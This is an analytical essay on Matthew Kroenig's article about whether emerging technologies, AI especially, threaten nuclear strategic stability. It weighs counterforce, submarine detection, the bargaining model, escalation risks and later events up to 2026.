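# Matthew Kroenig's "Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?" and the debate on AI and strategic stability

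## Strategic stability and why AI might weaken it

In the article *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021), the American political scientist Matthew Kroenig examines how six emerging technologies affect nuclear peace: artificial intelligence (AI), quantum information technology, hypersonic missiles (which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound), directed energy (lasers and microwave weapons), additive manufacturing (3-D printing) and biotechnology. Many specialists fear that some of these will make nuclear war more likely by exposing nuclear weapons to attack. Kroenig argues that the effect depends on which states hold the technology and what those states want.

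Kroenig is a professor of government and foreign service at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon strategist. The Atlantic Council (2026), a think tank in Washington, lists him as a vice president and senior director of its Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. In November 2018, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear and other man-made dangers, published an essay on the subject by Kroenig and Bharath Gopalaswamy. Kroenig wrote the longer article alone, and it appeared three years later in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, the US Air Force's academic journal. Some of his colleagues held the view he was arguing against. In November 2021, a few weeks before the article appeared, Barry Pavel and Christian Trotti of the Scowcroft Center published an op-ed in *Defense One* titled "New Tech Will Erode Nuclear Deterrence ..."

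### Why a secure second strike is thought to prevent war

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have no incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race to build arms (arms-race stability). Even hostile rivals can maintain crisis stability. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* explains that the United States and the Soviet Union did so through decades of antipathy because fear of nuclear war restrained both. Arms-race stability holds when new weapons leave the balance between rivals intact. Britain's first dreadnought battleship upset that balance in the 1900s and set off a naval race with Germany that lasted until the First World War.

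Some writers use "strategic stability" more broadly. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, defines it narrowly as the lack of any incentive for a disarming first strike and broadly as the lack of military conflict between nuclear-armed states. The difference matters for Kroenig, whose main fear is a regional war that grows into a nuclear one. Such a war would end stability in the broad sense even if no government ever saw a chance to disarm another.

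The usual account of how nuclear weapons keep the peace rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. A state that could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons might be tempted to try. But if enough of them would survive to destroy its own cities in return, hardly any gain would be worth that, so a leader who expects retaliation does not attack. A government that trusts its weapons to survive can also check a doubtful radar warning before responding, because it loses little by waiting, and it has less reason to match each new enemy missile with one of its own. Strategists call the situation in which both rivals have this capability mutual assured destruction (MAD). Kroenig traces the emphasis on survival to the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's 1959 essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror*.

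Counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities, could upset this arrangement. For most of the nuclear age, a counterforce attack good enough to prevent retaliation seemed infeasible.

### How technology could expose nuclear forces

Kroenig first cites the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press when he describes the fear that this protection is wearing away. They published *The New Era of Counterforce* in the journal *International Security* in spring 2017 and condensed it that year in a policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. They write that states have protected their nuclear weapons by hardening (putting them in reinforced silos and bunkers), concealment (moving and hiding them) and redundancy (keeping many weapons of different kinds).

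Greater accuracy has removed much of the value of hardening missile silos. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine-launched missile had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo; by 2017 Lieber and Press put the figure at about 90 percent. Firing two warheads at each of 200 silos would leave an average of about 166 missiles intact at the old accuracy and two at the new. Even at 90 percent, if each shot succeeds or fails independently, two warheads per silo have only about a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200. A third warhead per silo raises that chance to about 82 percent.

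Redundancy has shrunk too, because the nuclear powers cut their arsenals after the Cold War. Since a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets, Lieber and Press conclude that further cuts could be destabilising, a conclusion many supporters of arms control dislike.

That leaves concealment, the part of the argument that involves AI. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Sensors have since become cheap. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) compare the French SPOT satellites of 1986 to 1993 with today's commercial SkySats. The SPOT satellites weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million each and had a resolution of 10 metres. SkySats weigh 110 kilograms, cost under $5 million each and have a resolution of half a metre. Two SPOT satellites could photograph a given target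 once a day. The 21 SkySats can do so six times a day on average, and their operator, Planet, plans for up to 30.

Even 30 passes leave gaps of about 48 minutes, in which a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could cover 32 kilometres. An attacker would therefore have to combine photographs with radar, intercepted signals, drones and ground sensors. Human analysts could not read all of this data in time, but AI could. Kroenig lists sorting vast quantities of data quickly among AI's military uses, and notes that it makes enemy forces easier to track and target. Lohn and Geist (2018) had already made the same connection in *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They warned that AI's growing ability to make predictions from scattered sensors may lead states to fear for the missiles and submarines they count on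 for retaliation.

To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker must find the victim's weapons, hit them with fast, accurate missiles before they move or fire, and stop any that are still launched. Missile defences that would fail against 500 warheads might stop ten, so better sensors and better defences reinforce each other. Kroenig summarises the worry as a first strike using cyberattacks and conventional hypersonic missiles, with directed-energy defences stopping the retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present a stronger version to readers in the AI field in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that advanced AI might produce a "transparent ocean" that reveals submarines, pinpoint all mobile launchers and perhaps yield a working missile shield, leaving one state with a monopoly on strategic power.

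Lieber and Press do not go nearly that far. They argue that states can still deploy arsenals that survive, though with more effort, and that weaker states with smaller forces will face most of the strain. They also think American counterforce weapons have uses, including deterring wars and limiting the damage if deterrence fails, but could lead to arms races.

### Whether AI can find submarines and mobile missiles

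Submarines matter most here because navies treat them as the part of the force that nobody can find. Lieber and Press note that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during periods of the Cold War. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American submarines were vulnerable.

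A Chinese study in August 2025, led by Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, described an AI-driven system for hunting even the quietest submarines. Stephen Chen (2025) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that, according to a computer simulation, the system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. In *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal (2025) point out that the simulation assumed many layers of linked sensors and presumably a good deal of data on how the target sounds. China could lay such a network in waters it controls or across narrow straits, but would struggle to do so in the open ocean. The submarines most exposed near China's coast would be American attack submarines sent to defend Taiwan, rather than the ones that carry the American second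 strike.

Eli Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026) examines whether quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI could make missile submarines easier to detect. Sanchez found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise through underwater microphones, improves detection. He calls the gain evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. David Stupples (2025), a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, disagrees and writes that the ocean is becoming transparent to machines. Sanchez's judgment carries more weight for the submarines now at sea because he assesses the candidate technologies one at a time.

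Sanchez's finding applies only to forces that are hard to find today, and China's may not be among them. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), rates China's current missile submarines as far noisier than American and Russian ones and probably not survivable.

The same analysis covers mobile missiles, and Israel's June 2025 campaign against Iran provides a real case. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, a third of Iran's force. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 missiles and the later ones only tens. The comparison with Iraq in 1991 is striking, but AI was not the main reason for Israel's results. Israel had spent years infiltrating the Iranian military and had smuggled attack drones into the country. Iran's missiles were also conventional, so a launcher that Israel missed could not destroy a city.

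CSIS modeled an American counterforce strike on China. If China fills its new silo fields by 2035, at most two or three silo missiles would survive. Mobile missiles on high alert would fare better, but a strike in the 2030s could still reduce them to at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. Advocates of American missile defense think future systems should aim to stop attacks of about that size. CSIS still concludes that a disarming strike would remain very difficult. The United States would have to hold back warheads to deter Russia, its conventional cruise missiles could not reach silos deep inside China, and its aircraft might not control the sky long enough to hunt launchers.

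Technology also helps the side that hides. Fetter and Sankaran expect new ways to deceive an enemy's sensors, and large constellations of small satellites that would make warning and command systems harder to knock out. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist goes further and argues that AI may work as a "fog of war machine" that is better at producing convincing deception than at seeing through it.

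Govind Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that AI will affect deterrence more by lowering engineering costs than by interpreting sensor data. Pimpale says disarming strikes have been prevented more by their cost than by physical limits. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first, but if AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender gains the advantage. A state with a large AI lead could then afford fleets of radar satellites to spot submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

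Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold cost cut is ambitious. At the two launch companies whose accounts he uses, research and overhead make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, so automating all of it would lower costs by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper components and production. Pimpale expects this too, but his evidence is little more than the example of a satellite's star tracker. His plan for finding submarines also relies on sensors in space, which Sanchez judged to add nothing to detection. The argument is stronger as a warning about fast research, because a forecast that covers decades depends on a guess about how quickly new sensors will arrive, and AI that does much of the engineering could make that guess wrong.

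Fear of such a strike could do harm long before anyone could carry one out. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued that AI could lead to arms races, riskier nuclear postures and dangerously short response times even if deterrence survives.

### The bargaining model of war

Alongside this debate about weapons, Kroenig considers a more general theory, the bargaining model of war, for which he cites the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. In this model, war is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both know that the stronger state has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 50 to the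 stronger state (60 minus 10) and 30 to the weaker one (40 minus 10). Both would then prefer any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 to fighting. Uncertainty about power can prevent a deal. If the stronger state believes its chance of winning is 80%, it holds out for at least 70, while a rival that believes the odds are even will concede no more than 60. A shift in power can also prevent a deal, even when everyone agrees on the odds. Suppose the weaker state is about to acquire a weapon that raises its chance of winning from 40% to 80%. Once it has the weapon, it can demand at least 70, which leaves the other state 30 at most. It can promise today not to press the advantage, but nobody can enforce that promise later, and its rival can still get 50 by fighting now. Kroenig notes that new military technology can contribute to both problems by making the balance of power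 harder to judge and by changing it quickly.

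## Why Kroenig says the effect depends on who holds the technology

The theory of second strikes and the bargaining model both usually describe two unnamed states. Kroenig thinks this leaves out the most important thing about real nuclear powers, which is that they want different things from the international order. He complains that writers on new technology and nuclear risk rarely name countries, and instead ask whether a weapon would lead a generic nuclear power to attack another just like it. Other analysts now consider politics too. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, concludes that the effect of AI in nuclear weapons systems depends on the specific application and the geopolitical environment. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats AI and nuclear weapons as part of the rivalry between the United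 States, China and Russia.

### The six premises

Kroenig's argument has six premises:

1. States mostly use new technology to pursue aims they already have.
2. The United States and its allies benefit from the existing international order and want to keep it, which makes them status quo powers.
3. Russia and China want to change that order or its borders, which makes them revisionist powers.
4. If Russia or China gained a military edge in its own region, or believed it had one, its leaders would be more tempted to seize territory from a US ally or partner.
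5. Washington would probably come to the victim's defence.
6. The resulting war could turn nuclear.

Kroenig concludes that new technology will, on balance, support stability if the United States and its allies hold it, and threaten stability if Russia or China does. He compares technology to fire, which bakers and arsonists use for different purposes.

Kroenig's evidence about the United States comes mostly from the years after the Cold War, when it had no military equal. It used force against terrorists and rogue states, but did not attack a nuclear-armed great power or its allies. Kroenig finds it extremely difficult to imagine the United States using a new advantage to attack Russia or China. But he also accepts that greater power can make a state more ambitious, and he gives no reason why this should happen only to revisionist states.

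Kroenig cites Russia's invasions of Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, which he says Moscow launched to keep both countries out of Western institutions. China has not ruled out taking Taiwan by force and has territorial disputes with India, Japan and several countries in Southeast Asia. He also cites the International Crisis Behavior Project, an academic data set in which Moscow initiated 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents.

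The count of crises is lopsided enough to support the claim that a revisionist power starts more of them. It gives weaker support to the claim that a military advantage tempts such a power to attack. The Soviet Union provoked crises over Berlin and Cuba while the United States had far more nuclear weapons, though the Soviet army was stronger around Berlin. The count also depends on which event one treats as the start of a crisis, since Moscow shipped missiles to Cuba after the United States had placed missiles in Turkey.

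Kroenig fears a *fait accompli*, a seizure so quick that the United States must either accept it or fight a major war to reverse it. He says it is "likely, or at least possible" that the United States would fight, because abandoning a treaty ally would lead every other ally to doubt American promises. The United States has made only an ambiguous commitment to Taiwan.

Once such a war began, Russia might think it useful to fire some of its thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons early, and the United States announced in 2018 that it could respond with low-yield nuclear weapons. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but Kroenig reports that in unofficial talks Chinese experts have acknowledged a narrow range of exceptions. A war between nuclear powers does not have to turn nuclear. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*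 (2026) describes the May 2025 conflict in which India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan. The fighting escalated quickly but ended within days, and neither country used a nuclear weapon.

It follows that a technology can endanger nuclear peace without affecting nuclear forces, as long as it shifts the local balance of power in Eastern Europe or the Indo-Pacific. A cheaper way to land troops on Taiwan would be one example, even if it did not make American submarines easier to find. Kroenig is right that the debate about disarming strikes misses such cases. But almost any useful military improvement shifts some local balance a little, so this point does little to help governments decide which technologies to worry about most.

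### What the article says about AI

AI takes up only a few paragraphs of the article. Kroenig describes its use in tracking targets, in autonomous weapons that choose and attack targets themselves, and in drone swarms too large for a defender to stop. He mentions that new technology might threaten nuclear command systems or shorten the time for decisions, but he does not discuss AI inside those systems, for example as an aid to early warning or to a leader deciding whether to launch.

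Kroenig says autonomous weapons may make war easier to start because leaders would not have to risk their soldiers. That would be true of any state that had them, whatever its aims. In the earlier example of the disputed province, if machines cut each side's losses in a war from 10 points to 2, the range of deals that both prefer to fighting shrinks from 20 points to 4, so a smaller misjudgment is enough to prevent a settlement.

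Kroenig wrote in 2021 that the United States had important advantages over China, including its universities. China had fewer ethical constraints and, because of its large population and its surveillance, more data for training AI. It already led in facial recognition.

Five years later, computing power matters more than data in this contest. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, American models have a clear overall lead, while US export controls and a shortage of capital limit the computing power of Chinese laboratories. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. China cannot easily make up the shortfall with domestic chips. According to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, the most advanced process at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC costs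 40 to 50 percent more than that of its Taiwanese rival TSMC and produces about a third as many usable chips.

But the American lead is short. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites estimates that open Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months. Armed forces need years to absorb such technology, so a lead of a few months gives little advantage on the battlefield. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that rivals can also copy much of what they want from the publicly released models on which the Pentagon's systems depend, without breaking into the systems themselves.

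China is also strong in the hardware that a military would need to use AI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that China has 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations and leads in 66 of the 74 critical technologies that an Australian institute tracks. Kroenig's broader warning that China might get ahead in some military technologies has therefore held up better than his point about data. But if both countries have nearly the same AI, who holds it matters somewhat less, and the advantage goes to whichever country can build more machines and fit AI into its military faster.

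Kroenig does not appear to have publicly updated his view of AI and deterrence since 2023. His later commentary on nuclear matters concerns arsenals and missile defence. In a February 2025 *Foreign Policy* column listed by the Atlantic Council, he called for an American "Iron Dome". That June, the Atlantic Council reported, he told Times Radio that China's nuclear build-up, alongside Russia's arsenal, marked the start of a more dangerous nuclear age.

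### One drone swarm in Chinese and in American hands

In an undated Atlantic Council brief addressed to the Biden administration, Kroenig, Massa and Piliero illustrate the danger with drone swarms. An adversary could 3D-print large numbers of cheap autonomous drones and overwhelm American defences in a sudden attack on the Baltic states or Taiwan.

Suppose China has such a swarm. It first uses cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons to blind Taiwan and the United States. The drones then exhaust Taiwan's air defences and hit its ships, and Chinese troops land. Autonomous mines and laser defences keep the US Navy away while China consolidates control. The United States must then choose between war with a nuclear power and the loss of Taiwan.

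If the United States instead has the swarm and bases it within reach of the Taiwan Strait, the drones can sink landing ships faster than China can send them. Beijing sees that an invasion would probably fail and does not try one, so the war that might have turned nuclear never starts. Washington has taken a modest step in this direction. A $360 million deal would be the first American sale of attack drones to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technology* page.

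The example best supports Kroenig's argument if the American drones can only defend. A short-range drone on Taiwan cannot threaten a missile silo deep inside China. But a longer-range drone that can pick out a vehicle on a road could also be used to hunt the mobile launchers that carry part of China's nuclear force. Chinese planners would see that the same drone could serve either purpose, and they could not rely on American assurances about which one Washington intended.

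### How American advances look to Russia and China

This is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less secure. The dilemma can arise when neither state has aggressive aims, so it is a problem for Kroenig's argument even if he is right about what the United States wants.

Some evidence for Kroenig's general claim appeared three years before his article. In 2017, the research organisation RAND held three workshops with specialists in nuclear security and AI. Geist and Lohn (2018) wrote in the resulting report, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, that both Russia and China appear to believe the United States is trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces. Their *Bulletin* essay is based on this report.

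Geist and Lohn give the example of an American system for tracking the mobile missiles of a minor nuclear power. Russia and China fear that the same technology could develop into a threat to their own, more sophisticated forces. Even an imperfect system could cause trouble, because a rival only has to believe that it works. Geist and Lohn suggest that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. The system's owner could also pressure a rival in a crisis without using it.

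Russia's behaviour fits this account. Geist and Lohn say that Russian leaders once trusted mobile missiles to survive an attack, but worry about American technology seems to have led them to rely more on launching while an attack is under way. Russia has also returned to large silo-based missiles, which are tempting targets, and has developed Status-6, an autonomous, nuclear-powered undersea drone meant to carry a huge warhead to the American coast. Much of this stems from worry about American missile defences and precision weapons in general, so AI is only part of the cause.

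Kroenig could fairly answer that Russia has not attacked the United States out of this fear. But a government that plans to launch before enemy warheads land has little time to check a false alarm. He also treats an arms race as an alternative to the war he fears, whereas under the usual definition an arms race is itself a failure of strategic stability. American University's essay on new technology and nuclear risk predicts that states facing an AI advance they cannot match will race to catch up and become less willing to give up their nuclear weapons. If so, an American lead could keep the peace in the Taiwan Strait and still speed up China's nuclear build-up.

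### Which side has a reason to strike early

The bargaining model that Kroenig cites to support his argument also gives a reason to doubt it. In that model, a coming shift in power can lead to war because the state about to lose ground has a reason to attack. Kroenig applies the model to shifts in favour of Russia and China, but a shift in favour of the United States could have the same effect.

Suppose the American swarm will not be ready for two years. Beijing puts its chance of taking Taiwan at 60 percent today and 20 percent once the drones arrive. With the same stakes and costs as in the province example, fighting now is worth 50 to Beijing and waiting 30 at most. Beijing would do better to attack now, even though the United States only wants to prevent an invasion.

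This happens only if the shift is large. In the model, the drop in the value of winning must exceed the two sides' combined costs of war. Here, that means Beijing's chances must fall by more than 20 percentage points. If the risk of nuclear escalation raised the cost to 30 for each side, Beijing would have a reason to attack only if its chances fell by more than 60 points. Nuclear weapons therefore weaken the early-strike objection considerably, at least if leaders take their own costs seriously. The incentive to strike early is also weaker if the technology arrives slowly, because each year's loss is smaller.

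The same reasoning complicates Kroenig's scenario of a rising China. If Beijing knows that it will soon have a better army, it should wait, while Washington has a motive to fight early. Once the new army exists and both sides agree on what it can do, the model predicts a new bargain in China's favour without war. To explain a war, Kroenig needs the model's other cause of conflict, disagreement about the odds of winning. He does say that Moscow or Beijing may wrongly believe it has a usable advantage and may underestimate Washington. The danger he describes then comes as much from misjudgment as from revisionist aims.

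*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, takes the idea of an early strike much further. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they argue that a great power would fear for its survival if a rival alone developed superintelligence, meaning AI better than humans in every strategically important field. It would therefore attack the rival's data centres or their power supply before the project succeeded. Erica Lonergan, writing for Perry World House, cites the idea as an example of the hype about military AI. If their argument is right, though, good intentions would do little to protect the leading country, which in late 2026 is the United States.

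### Whether the United States is still a status quo power

Kroenig's description of the United States as a status quo power was easier to defend in 2021. By January 2026, President Trump was threatening military action in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally, and American forces had captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. If a revisionist power is one that wants to change the existing order or its borders, a sincere threat to take Greenland qualifies. That month the Council on Foreign Relations published "Everything but Territory", an analysis of Europe's response, and in March it released a podcast on why allies were not following the United States on Iran. Kroenig's second premise treats the United States and its allies as a single camp with a shared interest in the existing order, which has become harder to assume.

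Kroenig has defended American policy throughout. In January 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, he wrote in the *New York Times* that Trump was right to oust Maduro, and told Australian television that the Greenland threats were a negotiating tactic. In March, as the Atlantic Council also records, he said on CNN that American action in Iran was weakening an "axis of aggressors". (The Council's profile of Kroenig now describes him as a nonresident senior fellow and lists his vice presidency there among his former posts.)

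The war on Iran is consistent with the 2021 article, which allowed that status quo powers might use force against regional revisionists and named Iran as one. But it shows the United States using a military advantage for more than deterrence. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in that war, with AI helping to rank targets and assemble strike plans. They also used AI in Venezuela. If Iran belongs to an axis with Russia and China, as Kroenig's phrase suggests, it is harder to maintain that the United States does not attack its nuclear rivals' partners.

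Kroenig's narrowest prediction has held, since the United States has not gone to war with Russia or China. It did seize a Russian-flagged oil tanker in January 2026, which Kroenig praised as a sign of resolve. His wider claim, that American power generally reinforces the existing order, looks doubtful after the US threat over Greenland. Even if the threat was a bluff, Russia and China have to plan for the possibility that it was not.

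### Ukraine as a partial test

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, about two months after Kroenig's article appeared, supports what he wrote about Russia's aims. It also fits his remark that leaders may act on an imagined advantage, because Moscow expected a quick victory and did not get one. It is weaker evidence about technology, since Russia relied mainly on tanks, artillery and ordinary missiles, and no new weapon seems to have prompted the decision to invade.

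*False Sense of Supremacy* (Favaro and Williams, 2023) considers the war in Ukraine together with emerging technologies and the risk of nuclear escalation. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) uses "false sense of supremacy" to describe states' tendency to believe that advanced capabilities let them control escalation, and says this belief tends to make them more aggressive. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, likewise warns that some new technologies may make leaders overconfident and more willing to take risks in a crisis. Russia in 2022 is a good example of overconfidence, but the mechanism is not specific to revisionist states.

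The war in Ukraine provides the least evidence about the last two premises, that Washington would fight and that the resulting war could turn nuclear. The United States sent Ukraine weapons and money but did not send its forces to fight, and it had no treaty obligation to do so. Russia made nuclear threats but has not carried them out. Horschig (2025), in *On The Horizon*, writes that Moscow used nuclear signalling to deter Western support for Kyiv. If that signalling helped keep American troops out, it lowered the risk of a direct war between nuclear powers while making conquest easier to attempt. Taiwan, like Ukraine but unlike Poland and the Baltic states, has no defence treaty with the United States, so Ukraine is a worrying precedent for the case in which Kroenig's argument most depends on Washington fighting.

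## Whether technology itself can start a nuclear war, and what follows for arms control

Specialists often explain how a war, such as one over Taiwan, could turn nuclear by pointing to "use it or lose it" pressure, the pressure to launch nuclear weapons before an expected attack destroys them. Kroenig calls this a false dilemma because a government that fears for its weapons has many options besides firing them or waiting to lose them. Firing them is the riskiest and most damaging option because it starts a nuclear war. He adds that the explanation conflicts with mainstream deterrence theory, which expects leaders to be reluctant to attack another nuclear power deliberately.

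### Whether a frightened leader would launch first

A leader who expects an attack may no longer see peace as an option, which leaves a choice between launching now and launching later with whatever weapons survive. Suppose both sides' weapons are vulnerable, so whoever fires first destroys part of the force that would otherwise hit it. Suppose also that a country suffers a harm of 80 in a nuclear war if it strikes first, 100 if it strikes second, and zero if war is avoided. Launching now brings a certain harm of 80, while waiting brings an expected harm of 100 multiplied by the chance that the attack is coming. Launching is better only if the leader puts that chance above 80 percent. If most weapons on both sides would survive, striking first might reduce the harm only to 98, and the leader would have to be more than 98 percent sure.

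For rivals with secure forces, this calculation supports Kroenig, since hardly any warning is that certain. But a new weapon that cut the losses from striking first to 40 would make launching worthwhile whenever a state thought an enemy attack more than 40 percent likely, as it might in a bad crisis. Each side would know that the other was making the same calculation, which would make both more suspicious.

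A small nuclear power's missiles could not destroy enough American weapons to protect it from the United States. It might instead fire one or two, hoping to frighten Washington into stopping. James Acton writes in the 2018 chapter *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War* that a state afraid of losing its nuclear forces might use them first as a last resort, most likely in limited ways. Kroenig's objection is weaker against limited use, because he himself says that Russian leaders may see an advantage in using nuclear weapons early in a war with NATO. If fear of losing a conventional war could lead to that decision, fear of losing the weapons themselves could too.

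The pressure is greatest for short-range weapons. Pakistan has nuclear missiles with reported ranges of as little as 60 kilometres, meant to offset India's stronger army. They would have to be deployed near the front, where Indian forces could bomb or overrun them. If Pakistan lost these missiles, it could still strike Indian cities, but it would no longer have its means of halting an invasion. Acton warns that a state with such weapons might also let field commanders decide when to fire them.

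Kroenig does not list the other options he has in mind, but those that Acton describes carry their own risks. A threatened state could authorize commanders in advance to launch, issue nuclear threats to ward off the attack, or move its missiles out of their bases. An enemy could mistake any of these steps for preparation for a nuclear attack. During the Cold War, fear of a first strike led states to disperse their forces in crises, and none of them launched. That record supports Kroenig, although the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a major war against each other while their forces were on alert.

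### Attacks on systems with both nuclear and conventional uses

The threats to command systems and decision time that Kroenig mentions could also lead a government to wrongly believe that a nuclear attack has begun. He cites work by Acton and the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge on this danger, but the objections he then raises are about deliberate first strikes, and he never refutes the possibility of a mistake.

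Acton's main concern is inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate acts lead to nuclear use because they affect the other side in ways nobody intended. One cause is entanglement, his term for the growing interaction between nuclear and non-nuclear weapons. For example, American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles but also help regional defences intercept conventional ones. If China were losing a conventional war, it might attack the satellites to help its conventional missiles get through. The United States could mistake this for the first step in a nuclear attack and respond with nuclear threats.

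The same confusion could arise over China's DF-26 missile, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. American forces hunting conventional missiles might destroy nuclear ones by mistake, and Beijing might conclude that an attack on its whole nuclear force had begun. Some Chinese strategists already expect the United States to destroy their nuclear weapons one by one and call each strike an accident. Acton is less worried about a DF-26 already in flight, because the American arsenal would survive the impact and Washington could wait to find out which kind of warhead the missile carried.

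Computer networks create a similar problem, because a government that finds a virus in its nuclear command system cannot quickly tell whether the intruder wants to spy or to disable its weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* adds that cyber operations give states a reason to misrepresent the balance of power. A state that has secretly found a way to disable its rival's missiles cannot reveal this, because the rival would then fix the flaw. The rival therefore bargains as if it were stronger than it is, and in the bargaining model such a misjudgment can lead to war.

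A conventional campaign could also frighten a nuclear power. American plans for fighting near China have included disrupting enemy command networks and destroying the weapons that keep American forces at a distance. Strikes on Chinese air defences or warning radars could make China's nuclear weapons look vulnerable to further attack. Talmadge's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) assesses the risk of Chinese nuclear escalation in a conventional war. Acton cites the article when he warns that governments tend to be pessimistic about whether their arsenals would survive and could become far more so during a war.

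In several of these cases, the United States makes the alarming move. Its wish to preserve the existing order would not reassure a Chinese commander whose radar had just stopped working.

### How AI could mislead or hurry leaders

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, examines both sides of the case against AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He begins with a 1983 false alarm that did not involve machine learning, in which a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. This was the kind of third option that Kroenig has in mind, and Petrov found it only because he doubted the system.

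People who work with AI may be less inclined to doubt it because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. In experiments that Horowitz cites, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. These participants performed worse than those without the aid. They missed events that it did not flag, and followed its advice even when instruments that were always right contradicted it. An AI system for nuclear warning would have the further weakness of relying on simulated attacks for training, because its developers have no large collection of real ones.

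AI could also speed up conventional war so much that leaders fear losing before they have time to think. They might then decide in advance to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land, or let lower commanders decide whether to launch. Horowitz suggests that hypersonic missiles could have a similar effect, but that AI adds a temptation to hand over judgment to a machine.

He also gives reasons to expect restraint. Militaries want weapons that work, test them heavily and dislike giving up control over them. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in every action critical to the president's nuclear decisions. A faster warning system might give leaders more time to check an alarm. Horowitz thinks the use of AI in nuclear systems is at too early a stage for the evidence to settle the matter.

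### How far politics explains the risk

Acton wrote in 2018 that the risk of nuclear use was rising, "and not only as a result of politics". He agrees with Kroenig that politics would almost certainly be the main reason two nuclear powers came to the brink of war. Technology and military doctrine would be unlikely to start a war by themselves, but could be "pivotal in driving escalation" once one had begun.

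Kroenig mainly explains why a war would start, and Acton why it might turn nuclear. The risk of nuclear war is the chance of war multiplied by the chance that the war turns nuclear. Suppose a new American capability halves the yearly chance of war with China from 2 percent to 1 percent, but raises the chance that such a war turns nuclear from 10 percent to 30 percent. The yearly risk of nuclear war then rises from 0.2 percent to 0.3 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But Kroenig's conclusion about American technology holds only if the lower chance of war outweighs the higher chance of escalation, and he never compares the two.

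Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied the kind of regional war that Kroenig fears. Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, conclude that new technologies could significantly affect a series of nuclear decisions in such a war. The first is whether to bring nuclear weapons into the crisis at all, and the last is whether to escalate to all-out nuclear war.

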